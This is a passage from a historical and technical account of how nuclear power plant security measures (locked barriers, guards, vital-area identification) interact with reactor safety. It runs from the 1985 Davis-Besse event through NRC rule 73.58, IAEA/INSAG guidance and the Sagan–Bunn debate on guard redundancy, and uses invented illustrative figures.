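| 1:41:08 | An operator tries to start the emergency supply early but presses the two buttons for low steam pressure instead of low water level. The control system treats both steam generators as ruptured and shuts off their water. |
| 1:41:31 to 1:41:44 | Both emergency pumps run too fast and stop. |
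| 1:42 | The shift supervisor corrects the button error, but the two valves that should let the water through do not reopen. |
| 1:44 | The control room staff have run out of options there, and operators go into the plant to work on the equipment by hand. |
| 1:47:48 and 1:49:28 | Operators open the two valves. |
| 1:51:30 | Water from a small electric start-up pump reaches one steam generator. |
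| 1:53:22 and 1:54:46 | The emergency pumps begin to deliver substantial flow, one after the other. |
| About 2:00 | The event is over. |

The plant had no feedwater for nearly 12 minutes, and both steam generators essentially boiled dry. The operators prevented major damage and any abnormal release of radioactivity. According to estimates the NRC used, core damage would have begun after about half an hour.

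The operators had to get past locks at several points. The emergency pump room was three levels below the control room, and its only entrance was a padlocked hatch. Two operators ran down the stairs, and the one with the keys threw them to his colleague, who was about 10 feet ahead. The colleague had the padlock off by the time the other caught up. The two valves that had failed to reopen were also chained and locked. The shift supervisor sent men to open them and gave one of them the key, and they opened both valves in about three and a half minutes.

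One operator was worried as he ran because he had no key to the locked valve and no door keys. He had a plastic card for the card readers, but such cards had broken and failed before.

The longer delay began once the operators were inside the pump room. They had to reset the pump turbines and then open a stiff valve against full steam pressure, which neither had done before. They struggled for about five minutes until a more experienced colleague arrived with a valve wrench. The NRC team blamed too little hands-on training. With more, the operators could have restored emergency feedwater about five minutes sooner.

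A precaution against accidents also delayed the operators. Until January 1985, staff could start the electric pump with one switch in the control room. Toledo Edison then shut four of its valves and removed its fuses, because a break in the pump's pipes could have damaged the emergency pumps in the same area. On the night of the event, the assistant shift supervisor had to fetch a key, open the valves and put the fuses back, working in four different places. He took about four minutes, although others had needed 15 to 20 in practice.

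The investigators concluded that locked doors and valves "had the potential for significantly hampering operator actions" and had been a significant concern to the operators. They did not find that locks caused the loss of feedwater or delayed the recovery. According to NRC's *Issue 122*, the operators reached the pump room "with no reported difficulty", and Taylor also says that security did not deny them timely access. Not all the locks were for security. Plants also lock valves because opening one by mistake can be dangerous or expensive.

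### Whether to review every locked door

After Davis-Besse the NRC considered making each plant evaluate the net effect of its barriers on safety and remove a barrier, or add another way in, where necessary. Its staff estimated how often a locked door might turn a loss of feedwater into a melted core. For a plant with two emergency pumps, they assumed 0.67 lasting losses of main feedwater a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the emergency system fails, and a 1.5 per cent chance that last-resort cooling fails too. They put the chance of a mistake at the door, such as bringing the wrong key, at 10 per cent, and the chance of not recovering from it at another 10 per cent:

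0.67 × 0.001 × 0.015 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1/10,000,000 per year.

Removing this risk would reduce the public's expected radiation dose over 30 years by 0.45 man-rem, counting the doses of everyone exposed. The review would cost at least $200,000 per plant, or about $444,000 per man-rem saved. The NRC gave the matter low priority, then dropped it after setting a benchmark of $2,000 per man-rem in 1995.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the emergency system's chance of failure. By the NRC's count, Davis-Besse had needed its system about five times in eight years, and it failed once. If the chance of failure were 1 in 5, and everything else stayed the same, the review would cost only about $2,200 per man-rem, close to the benchmark. Five uses are too few to give a reliable rate, and the NRC dealt separately with the faults in the emergency system. But the case for checking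 the doors was strongest at plants whose other defences were weak, which an average for a typical plant doesn't show. The 10 per cent figures were also assumed rather than measured.

### Later cases and the limits of the evidence

In 1986 the NRC sent plants an information notice about delayed access to safety equipment in emergencies. The notice followed two events in 1985, one at Davis-Besse, in which access controls hampered operators or could have. Taylor adds that some of the controls were for administrative purposes or radiation protection, not security.

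On 9 December 1986 a pipe burst at Surry, and the escaping steam disabled equipment that controlled access to part of the plant. The NRC was concerned about whether an equipment operator could get out safely. Calculations that treat a jammed door as independent of the accident miss this kind of failure, in which the accident itself disables a security system just when someone needs to pass through it. In 1992 Taylor knew of no other notable conflict between safety and security since Davis-Besse.

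Between 1986 and 1992, NRC teams also looked for such conflicts at 50 sites. They interviewed the security manager and operations staff, walked through the plant to see whether people could reach safety equipment quickly, and checked that the guards' radios would not interfere with plant operations. They found potential safety problems that needed attention at only two sites, and the operators corrected them. Taylor concluded that no single security measure had a significant effect on safety, and that locked barriers, access controls and many separate compartments together had a small effect. These reviews are better evidence than a few incidents, although an inspector walking through a plant would have trouble noticing that steam could disable a door.

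The evidence is therefore limited to a handful of events, all in the United States, and none of them shows a security measure making an accident worse. Taylor notes that many other countries had modelled their protection on the American system, so they may have had similar problems, but the American cases cannot show that they did.

The NRC knew about the conflict between security and safety well before 2001 and mostly treated it as a matter of access. It corrected problems at individual plants and, with the 1986 rule, required every operator to provide for rapid entry and exit. Taylor says that it carried out most of the 1983 committee's recommendations. But it did not impose a general duty to assess how security changes might affect safety, and vice versa, until 2009.

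## 2001 to 2009: the September 11 attacks and a legal duty to manage both

The NRC's official assumptions about an attack on a reactor hardly changed between the 1970s and 2001. Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2010 that a plant in the 1990s had to be able to defeat one team of three attackers, helped by one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. According to Lyman, the number of attackers stayed small because officials believed that intelligence agencies would notice any larger conspiracy. They also believed that terrorists were not willing to die.

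On 11 September 2001, 19 men in four teams hijacked airliners after months of undetected preparation inside the United States. None of their targets was nuclear, but the attacks showed that a large group willing to die could prepare without being caught. Guards at a nuclear plant have a second chance to catch a thief as he leaves, but they must stop a suicidal saboteur before he reaches the right pumps and cables with explosives. That is a reason to put more barriers, armed posts and access checks around this equipment, which operators must also be able to reach quickly in an accident.

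### Orders first, rules later

The NRC put all plants on heightened alert immediately after the attacks, and some state governors sent National Guard troops. The agency then issued orders, which bind licence holders without the long public consultation that a new regulation requires.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2002 | Order on temporary security measures, including preparations for large fires and explosions that became known as B.5.b |
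| 7 January 2003 | Order on vetting people before they receive unescorted access |
| 29 April 2003 | Two orders, one on training guards and one revising the design basis threat |
| 29 October 2004 | NRC finishes reviewing the plants' new security plans |
| 19 March 2007 | Regulation on the design basis threat |
| 27 March 2009 | Regulation on power reactor security, including section 73.58 |

The details are secret, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which announced the last of these regulations, outlines the results. Plants added guards, patrols, posts and barriers, checked vehicles farther from the buildings, did more thorough background checks on employees, and coordinated more closely with the police.

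In April 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also set up an Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, with staff from several parts of the agency. Security now had its own director, equal in rank to the head of the office responsible for reactor safety. In October 2004 the NRC's web page *Nuclear Security and Safeguards* still used the older American term for this work, "safeguards and security".

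A separate office could introduce security measures quickly, but questions that concerned both safety and security now had to pass between two offices. One regulation allowed an operator to modify its plant without NRC approval if the change stayed within limits drawn from the safety analysis, and another allowed it to change its security plan without approval if the plan remained as effective as before. The 1986 rule on rapid entry and exit covered doors in an emergency. But no regulation explicitly required engineers and security managers to tell each other what they were about to change, or when.

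Before September 2001, the NRC's staff had started to revise the security regulations, which were more than 20 years old, but the attacks and the orders that followed delayed the work. As a result, the NRC did not propose a rule on checking how security and safety changes affect each other until October 2006, although plants had rebuilt their security by the end of 2004.

### The size of the threat

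The number of attackers in the 2003 design basis threat is secret. *Time* magazine reported in 2005 that it was less than double the old figure. The NRC called the 2003 threat the "largest reasonable threat" against which a private guard force should have to defend under existing law.

Critics objected that this described the guards' abilities instead of the terrorists'. GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, partly supported them in 2006. By Lyman's account, it found that NRC staff had shortened their list of advanced weapons after the industry objected, and that the commissioners had then removed two more weapons that were commonly available. Many people believe these were rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre sniper rifles. GAO urged the NRC to remove the appearance that it chose threats based on what the industry thought it could afford to defeat.

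The commissioners responded by forbidding their staff to consider the cost to licensees when they assessed a new weapon or tactic. The NRC and the industry also maintained that defence against stronger attackers was the government's job, as the AEC had argued about Cuba in the 1960s. This division protects the public only if the government is ready to step in, and Lyman thought it had taken only "baby steps" towards that.

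He gave the example of the new Department of Homeland Security. Between 2005 and 2007 it reviewed 65 plant sites and identified about 1,800 possible improvements, but it had no power to impose any of them. In 2003 it offered to pay for a floating barrier to protect the water intake at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The owner, Dominion, declined, presumably to avoid the cost of maintenance, and the NRC did not intervene because its rules did not require a barrier.

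In 2005 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise the design basis threat by regulation. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) turned the requirements of the earlier orders into general rules. Within two months the consumer group Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group based near the Diablo Canyon plant, challenged the regulation in a federal appeals court with Public Citizen's *Petition for Review* (2007). The court upheld the regulation in 2009.

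### Aircraft

The 2007 regulation did not require plants to defend themselves against aircraft. Soon after the attacks, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, published a study arguing that a jet crashing into a plant would not endanger the public. A 1988 test by Sandia National Laboratories provided some evidence for this. An F-4 fighter hit a simulated containment wall at 481 miles an hour and broke up after penetrating about two inches of concrete. Dale Klein, an NRC commissioner, said on television in 2008 that an aircraft would generally "bounce off".

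But an airliner is several times heavier than a fighter, and much of the equipment that cools the core is outside the containment. The NRC commissioned its own studies and kept the results secret. Lyman quotes a 2003 interview in which another commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, said that industry representatives had wanted the agency to slow the studies down because the results for a Boeing 767 would not match what the industry had told the public. This is one commissioner's recollection, and nobody outside the government can check it against the studies.

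Some critics wanted large steel barriers around existing reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012), the NRC refused because it considered its existing fire and explosion requirements sufficient. Its 2009 security rule instead requires each plant to have procedures for responding to a warning of a possible imminent aircraft attack. Operators would stop moving fuel, top up water supplies, start generators, and spread key staff and equipment around the site. They may also switch off the lights to make the buildings harder to find.

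The NRC had proposed to put these procedures in an appendix about the guards' plans for responding to an attack. Commenters pointed out that much of the work did not belong to the guards. The agency then moved the procedures to the general conditions of a reactor licence, which made a measure against terrorists part of the reactor operators' ordinary duties.

In 2009 the NRC went further for new reactors, requiring designers to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft and, if necessary, add features so that the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact. GE-Hitachi's analysis of its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor showed that an aircraft could break into the building that housed an important emergency cooling system, so the design gained another, independent source of water, which would also help in an ordinary accident.

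Westinghouse redesigned the concrete building that shields its new reactor to better withstand an aircraft impact, using a steel and concrete composite for part of it. The NRC rejected the new design and would not accept it until Westinghouse showed, through changes and tests, that the building would still perform its safety function.

### Mock attacks and tired guards

The critics' most concrete evidence came from mock attacks, in which a team with the abilities of the design basis threat tries to destroy a "target set", a group of equipment whose combined loss would damage the fuel. Before September 2001 the attackers won at nearly half of the sites, although managers had months of notice. In December 2001 Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, defended the programme in a letter to a senator. He argued that the agency's specialists had designed the exercises to probe weaknesses they had already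 identified, so finding a weakness did not mean that real attackers would have succeeded.

That interpretation of the failures is fair, but the exercises were voluntary and the NRC could not penalise a plant for failing. The NRC later made the exercises compulsory and ran them every three years instead of every eight. In 2008 the defenders failed in 2 of 24 inspections. Lyman accepted that security had improved, but noted that the results did not distinguish a plant that won easily from one that barely held out and might lose to a slightly stronger force.

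Exercises also reveal little about how guards perform on an ordinary night shift. After the attacks, many plants met the new security demands through overtime, and some guards worked six 12-hour shifts a week. In 2007 a whistleblower gave a television station video of guards sleeping at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the owner, Exelon, dismissed its security contractor. Limits on guards' hours took effect in 2008, more than five years after the problem arose. They normally allow 48 hours a week on 12-hour shifts. The NRC included them in its fitness-for-duty rules, which also cover reactor operators.

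### What section 73.58 requires

The duty to manage safety and security together began with a petition that the NRC published in June 2003. In it, two of the agency's critics, the Union of Concerned Scientists and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, proposed that operators check every planned modification, test or experiment for any loss of protection against sabotage. If there was a loss, the operator would need the NRC's approval to go ahead.

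The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave two further reasons for a rule. Security had become more complicated since 2001, so safety and security measures were more likely to conflict. Changes to facilities or their security arrangements had also had adverse effects because nobody had assessed them properly, as the commission described in a notice it sent to plants in 2005.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (Section 73.58 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires a licensee to "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security" before it changes the plant, conditions at the site, or security. This includes adverse effects on the site emergency plan.

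If a security manager wants to put concrete blocks across a service road to keep truck bombs away from the diesel generators, she must first find out whether the blocks would harm safety. The assessment may be qualitative or numerical, and here it might be enough to discover that the fire engine uses the road. She must then tell the people affected, such as the fire crew and the control room supervisor. The plant must also compensate for the conflict so that it still meets its safety and security requirements, perhaps by using a barrier that a guard can lower or by keeping a pump and hoses on the other side.

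The engineers have the same duty. If they plan to cut a temporary opening in the wall of a vital area to bring in a new pump, they must first tell the security staff, who may post a guard there until the opening is closed.

The rule also covers unplanned, or "emergent", activities. A storm may disable a row of cameras, or a valve may fail at night and the repair crew may need a locked door to stay open. The plant then has to make the same assessment in much less time. The rule covers changes to procedures, maintenance, staff assignments and access restrictions.

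The NRC wanted operators to adjust their existing work procedures so that conflicts seldom arose, and did not expect a fresh assessment of every routine job. Operators do not have to write their assessments down, because the agency did not want paperwork to delay urgent work. This is sensible in the middle of a storm, but inspectors cannot easily tell a careful assessment from none at all, and the rule produces no record of how often conflicts occur. The NRC did not adopt the petitioners' idea of prior approval. The section also applies only to operating power reactors, so it leaves out fuel factories, where theft is a greater concern.

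Companies complained that the NRC seemed to want a large new programme and to ignore the ones they already had. The agency replied that it did not intend this and expected plants to use their existing procedures as much as possible. It left the details to guidance, which it published in 2009.

Some were also unsure why the NRC needed the rule. The agency said that section 73.58 spelled out what its regulations already implied, since a plant whose security barriers made it unsafe was breaking the safety rules. It also justified the section as a substantial improvement in safety that was worth the cost, the usual test for imposing new requirements on existing plants. The two explanations are compatible because the older rules applied once a conflict had left a plant below standard, while section 73.58 requires the operator to look for the conflict beforehand.

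Some commenters complained more generally that the 2009 rule went beyond the orders of 2002 and 2003. The NRC answered that it had always described the orders as temporary, and that it had since learned from inspections, mock attacks and its review of the security plans. Other commenters thought the rule merely wrote an inadequate status quo into law.

Plants had until 31 March 2010 to comply. The rule affected 104 reactors at 65 sites, according to the *Draft Supporting Statement* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In late 2009 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked for nine more months to meet some of the requirements, including those on physical barriers and detection systems. In the institute's survey, reported in the NRC's *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, 24 sites intended to seek exemptions from the deadline and 9 more were considering it, together about half of all sites.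 The NRC refused to move the date for everyone, so plants that wanted more time had to apply individually.

Lyman called this foot-dragging and singled out the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that wanted more than two extra years. The company replied that it already met the requirements issued after the attacks and would complete several of the new ones on time. It had asked for a long extension so that unforeseen delays would not force it to ask again.

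### New international agreements

In September 2001 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked the Director General to review the agency's work against nuclear terrorism. In March 2002 the Board of Governors approved the first nuclear security plan, which ran until 2005. Its eight areas of work included border detection, the security of radioactive sources, nuclear material accountancy, and the weaknesses of nuclear plants. Member states paid for most of the plan through voluntary contributions, so funding was less certain for security than for safeguards.

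The strongest new obligation came from United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear weapons technology abroad, had recently been exposed. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for related materials and protect them physically, which makes accountancy a defence against theft as well as a check on governments. These duties apply even to India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the resolution calls only for "appropriate effective" measures and leaves each state to decide what that means.

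The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2005 and which took effect in 2007, deals mainly with crimes and extradition. Under the convention, damaging a nuclear facility in a way that risks a release of radioactive material is an offence if the attacker intends serious harm. One article covers safety, security and safeguards. A state that seizes nuclear material from terrorists must hold it under any IAEA safeguards that apply, and must take into account the agency's recommendations on physical protection and its health and safety standards.

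In July 2005 the parties to the physical protection convention agreed to extend it to cover nuclear facilities, sabotage, and the domestic use and storage of nuclear material. The amendment sets out 12 principles. Two of them, defence in depth and security culture, have close counterparts in reactor safety, but none deals with security measures that interfere with safety. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties and did not take effect until May 2016.

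The IAEA began its Nuclear Security Series in 2006 with a technical guide to border monitoring equipment. A 2007 guide on protecting power plants against sabotage drew on safety engineering methods. States do not have to follow the series, and the agency kept it apart from its safety standards. According to the 2023 report by AdSec and INSAG for the IAEA, the agency still drafted the two sets of documents through separate but coordinated processes.

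In 2006 the agency had also written into its basic safety principles that safety and security measures must not compromise each other. The General Conference took the same position in a 2008 resolution, but unlike section 73.58, the resolution placed no legal duty on any operator. That year Japan proposed treating safeguards together with safety and security. INSAG's 2010 report addressed how a plant and its regulator could meet the demands of both safety and security in practice.

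## 2010 to 2012: how a joint review of safety and security works

INSAG-24, a 2010 report for the IAEA, was INSAG's first detailed study of how safety and security affect each other. INSAG's safety experts wrote it with help from AdSec, the agency's security advisers, but took sole responsibility for the text. The two groups first wrote a joint report in 2023. INSAG-24 is not binding, but it describes what a plant has to do to manage safety and security together, which section 73.58 of the American rules mostly left to guidance. It leaves out safeguards because INSAG thought they seldom affect safety at a power plant in the way that security does.

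### A shared aim and conflicting measures

At a power plant, safety and security both exist mainly to prevent a large release of radioactive material. INSAG therefore presumed that the acceptable risk is the same whether an accident or an attack causes the release. People living nearby gain little if an operator spends heavily to make a pipe less likely to burst but leaves it easy to blow up. This principle is hard to apply without a reliable estimate of how often attacks will occur.

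The table below gives most of INSAG's examples of measures that affect both fields.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Containment building | Holds in radioactive material after an accident | Shields the reactor from attackers |
| Duplicate safety equipment | Keeps the plant safe if one set fails | Forces attackers to wreck several targets |
| Passive systems, which need no action by staff | Leave less room for human error | Are harder to tamper with |
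| Access controls | Keep unqualified staff away from vital equipment | Keep out intruders, weapons and explosives |
| Delay barriers | Can hold up operators, firefighters and people escaping | Hold up attackers |
| Firing positions for guards | Put safety equipment, or the way to it, in the line of fire | Let guards cover an attacker's route |
| Heavy bunkers around equipment | Make inspection and maintenance harder | Make the equipment harder to destroy |
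| Cutting the power to an area for maintenance | Lets staff do the work | Can switch off cameras and alarms |
| Quick emergency exits | Let workers escape | Can give an intruder a way in |

Stephen Koenick, an IAEA safety officer, taught many of these examples on a course the following summer. His *Safety and Security Interface* (Koenick, 2011) listed doors and barriers both as features that serve safety and security together and as features that put them in conflict. A thick door can shield workers from radiation and slow down an intruder, but it can also keep a fire crew out.

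INSAG wanted experts in both safety and security to examine every change to a plant's design, layout or procedures, from the first plans until decommissioning. Refuelling needs particular care because many outside contractors arrive at once and the staff switch off equipment that normally protects the plant.

### Who gives the orders

INSAG recommended that a single management structure at each site be responsible for both safety and security. If a fire breaks out while intruders may be on the site, someone has to decide within minutes whether to unlock the doors. Two managers who report to different superiors could give opposite orders.

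The same problem arises when police or soldiers come to help. INSAG said they should generally consult the operator before acting on site. For example, commandos might want to cut the power to a building to blind the attackers inside, without knowing that this would stop a cooling pump. For situations that leave no time to ask, the operator and the state should agree on procedures in advance.

A single manager may still favour the field he or she knows better. Because security staff and other plant staff have such different backgrounds, INSAG wanted each group to learn why the other's work matters. INSAG also saw advantages in a single regulator for both fields but was content with two if they consulted each other. Berg and Seidel (2014), who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection, went further in *Interface between nuclear safety and security* and thought it desirable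 to merge the regulators.

Joint exercises show whether these arrangements work. In INSAG's example, a group of attackers enters a plant and tries to cause an accident. The guards deal with this at first, but the reactor operators soon have to keep the fuel cool while the fighting continues. The guards must avoid damaging safety equipment, and the operators must avoid opening a route for the attackers.

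Less dramatic scenarios can be just as instructive. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface Workshop* (Natha, 2022), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, includes a fire alarm and an ambulance at the gate. The fire might be an accident, or somebody might have started it to draw the guards away. The guards at the gate need a quick way to check that the ambulance crew is genuine, such as a call from the control room before the ambulance arrives, and they can send a vehicle to escort it.

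### Reviewing a new locked barrier

Suppose the security manager at a plant wants to put a locked steel barrier in the corridor leading to a valve. If the automatic controls fail in an accident, operators must open this valve by hand within 30 minutes to keep the reactor cool. Attackers could cause a serious accident by wrecking both the valve and some other equipment. The figures in this example are invented.

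Berg and Seidel list four questions to ask about a planned change: whether it could make a system less reliable, lengthen the response times of emergency or security staff, interfere with detecting intruders, or weaken the security plan. In this case response times matter most, and the safety and security sides measure different ones.

The security staff compare how long the attackers and the guards need once an alarm goes off at the outer fence. The attackers need four minutes to reach the valve and one to wreck it, while the guards need seven minutes to arrive in force, so the attackers finish two minutes before the guards arrive. With a barrier that takes four minutes to cut through, the guards would arrive two minutes before the attackers could finish. The barrier would help only if someone noticed the attackers before they got through it, so the fence alarm has to work as well.

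The safety engineers time the operators. The control room staff need 12 minutes to recognise the problem and decide to open the valve. The operators then take five minutes to reach it and six to turn it, finishing after 23 minutes. An electronic lock on the barrier adds half a minute if it works. But if the power is out, they have to fetch a key from a guard post, which takes nine minutes, so they finish after 32 minutes, two minutes too late.

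The engineers should time a drill in the dark, with a crew that has not done the job recently, because the accident in which operators need the valve may also cut the power or fill the corridor with steam. The average delay would understate the danger, since the power is nearly always on. At Davis-Besse in 1985, operators lost about five minutes on equipment they had never worked by hand.

The two groups can then compare the options.

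| Option | Operators finish (limit: 30 minutes) | Attackers finish | Guards arrive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 23 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | Guards come too late |
| Barrier with electronic lock, spare key at guard post | 23.5 minutes, or 32 without power | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | Operators may come too late |
| Barrier whose lock opens when the power fails | 23.5 minutes, or 23 without power | 9 minutes, or 5 if they cut the power | 7 minutes | Attackers may learn how to open it |
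| Barrier with spare key in an alarmed box by the control room | 24 minutes at most | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | Attackers may seize the key |
| No barrier, guards posted nearer | 23 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Extra guards on every shift |

The key in the alarmed box and the nearer guard post each give the operators and the guards enough time. The plant could also fit the valve with a battery-powered motor so that nobody has to go there, but it would then have to protect the motor's cables. If the corridor has two entrances and the operators need only one, blocking the other may be best.

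INSAG expected that specialists working together could resolve many conflicts with specific solutions like these. Where they cannot, it recommended the option that minimises the overall risk to the public. That requires comparing the risk of an accident with the risk of an attack, and only the accident's probability can be usefully estimated. A more practical test, applied here, is whether the operators succeed in a severe accident and whether the guards succeed against the design basis threat. An option that fails on either count needs more work.

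The review also has to cover ordinary days. Donald Norman, a psychologist who writes about design, argued that the most dedicated workers will defeat security measures that get in the way of their work. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives examples of workers propping locked doors open with waste baskets and writing down long passwords. If maintenance staff pass through the new barrier 20 times a day, someone will eventually leave it open, and it will no longer provide the four minutes of delay assumed in the security plan. A lock that opens in two seconds would help more than an alarm for a door left open.

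### From a safety model to a list of rooms

This review assumed the valve was worth guarding. Safety specialists have to pick out such targets from a plant's thousands of components.

Engineers at Sandia had developed a method for this. *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* (2005) starts with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that cause an accident. In a small invented cooling system, for example, pump A runs on power supply PA, pump B runs on power supply PB, and either pump alone can cool the reactor.

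The plant loses pump A if A or PA fails, and pump B if B or PB fails. It loses all cooling only if it loses both pumps. The smallest combinations of failures that cause this are {A, B}, {A, PB}, {PA, B} and {PA, PB}.

If each item fails independently with a probability of 0.01, each combination has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the four add up to about 0.0004. The exact figure is slightly lower because the sum counts some cases more than once.

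This figure does not measure the danger from sabotage, because an attacker chooses his targets. If he can reach both pumps with explosives, the probability that the plant loses cooling is close to 1.

Analysts decide what to guard by reversing the fault tree to find what must survive. The plant keeps its cooling if A and PA both survive, or if B and PB both survive. Guarding A and PA is therefore enough, since each of the four combinations includes A or PA. Guarding only the two pumps would not be enough, because an attacker could destroy both power supplies.

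This answer depends on the guarded pump being ready to run. If attackers destroy B and PB, the plant relies on A and PA, and there is a chance of about 0.02 that at least one of them is out of order anyway. That is 50 times the original 0.0004. When mechanics take pump A apart for maintenance, the guards have to protect B and PB instead, so the mechanics must tell the guards beforehand.

An attacker who enters one room may be able to sabotage several items. *Vital Area Identification* (2008), a Sandia report on American power plants, therefore replaces each act of sabotage in the model with the area where someone could carry it out. Suppose that in the invented system both power supplies are in one room and each pump has its own room. An attacker could then stop all cooling only by wrecking the supply room or both pump rooms.

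The guards still have to protect two rooms, but one must now be the supply room, and the other can be either pump room. The layout also matters for accidents. The following table assumes that, in addition to the random failures, each room has a 0.001 probability of a fire that destroys everything in it.

| Layout | Smallest sets of rooms an attacker must wreck | Rooms to guard | Probability of accidental loss of cooling |
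|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate rooms | One room from each pump's pair | Two: the rooms of one pump and its supply | 0.00048 |
| Both supplies in one room, pumps in separate rooms | The supply room alone, or both pump rooms | Two: the supply room and either pump room | 0.0014 |
| Each pump in a room with its own supply | Both rooms | One: either room | 0.00044 |

Putting the two supplies together makes an accidental loss of cooling about three times as likely and lets an attacker succeed by reaching just one place. Putting each pump with its own supply is best for both safety and security, and leaves only one room to guard. In a finished plant, however, this could mean moving heavy equipment and cables, so managers would probably settle for a fire wall and another locked door.

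The method depends on a safety model, which designers of a new type of reactor may not have completed yet. Safety analysts may also leave out a thick-walled tank because it almost never breaks by chance, although an attacker with explosives could breach it. Security specialists have to add such items to the model. They should also walk through the plant, because drawings may not show that a cable for pump B runs through pump A's room.

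The IAEA's *Identification of vital areas at nuclear facilities* (2012) offered the method to all its member states. The agency's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) has since replaced that guide and also covers attacks from outside the site. The newer guide includes operators' actions among the things that may need protection. In the earlier example, a plant would have to protect the operators' route to the valve as well as the valve.

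### Openness in safety, secrecy in security

The plant has to keep the finished list of rooms secret because it identifies the shortest ways to cause an accident. INSAG noted that even an ordinary probabilistic safety assessment can show an attacker a path to serious damage, and recommended protecting such details.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Matthew Bunn of Harvard University and Scott Sagan of Stanford University explain that nuclear operators routinely exchange reports of safety incidents through the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. They found nothing comparable in security, and they think this is one reason why managers underestimate the threat from dishonest employees.

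INSAG gave two reasons for secrecy in security, which were to hide weak points and to avoid inspiring further attacks with news of one. Neither secrecy in security nor openness in safety suits every case. Residents need some general information about security to trust it, and a safety incident may reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. If a flood in one room disables both cooling systems, similar plants need to know soon, but a public report that names the room would also help a saboteur. The operator could send those plants the full details and publish a version without the location.

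People who review a change together have to share some secret information. In the barrier example, the engineers have to know how the lock behaves without power, but most of them don't need to know that the guards take seven minutes. At least one person must see both sets of figures, or nobody can tell whether a compromise works. Secrecy can also weaken security, because outsiders cannot point out errors in an analysis they cannot read.

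### Can more guards reduce security?

Redundancy means having more components than necessary, such as the two pumps, so that the system still works if one fails. After September 2001, many experts in effect wanted to apply the same idea to guards by hiring more of them. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could reduce security, and he gave three ways it might happen.

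An extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. Sagan gave the example of a jet airliner in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Another engine may keep the aircraft flying if the rest stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy the others. Boeing used this kind of analysis to decide that two engines would be safer than three or more on its 777. An extra guard poses a similar risk if he secretly works for the attackers.

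A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose that each honest guard has an even chance of stopping an attack, that guards act independently, and that one guard in a hundred is an accomplice who can disable the entire defence. The chance that a force of *n* guards stops the attack is then

0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

This is about 50 per cent for one guard and rises to 93 per cent for six. It then falls to 82 per cent for 20, because each new guard adds more risk of betrayal than strength.

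Sagan also argued that people make less effort if they expect others to do the job, which he called social shirking. This can happen with backup guards but not with backup pumps. Finally, he argued that people may take greater risks because they feel protected, and he explained the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 this way. Managers agreed to launch in unusually cold weather partly because each critical joint had a second rubber seal in case the first one leaked, but the cold had stiffened both. At a nuclear site, a manager might relax background checks because the guard force is large.

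Bunn (2004) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as independent components, and warned that a plant that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork the guards, check recruits less carefully or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some American plants after 2001.

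But Bunn pointed out that Sagan had not shown that any plant had too many guards, and that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried other assumptions, in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The following results assume that the guards' chances of stopping an attack are independent.

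| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Six guards provide no protection in this model only because it subtracts. Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think a handful of colleagues makes each guard useless. Those managers could be wrong, but it is hard to believe that six guards are worth nothing.

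More guards can also make each one more effective. Some American guards said that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if the force were larger. Bunn also doubted that one accomplice would ruin a large force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four, but with 20 guards it would be 19 against four. This answers Sagan if the accomplice waits for the fight to join the attackers, but it is less reassuring if he has already switched off the alarms.

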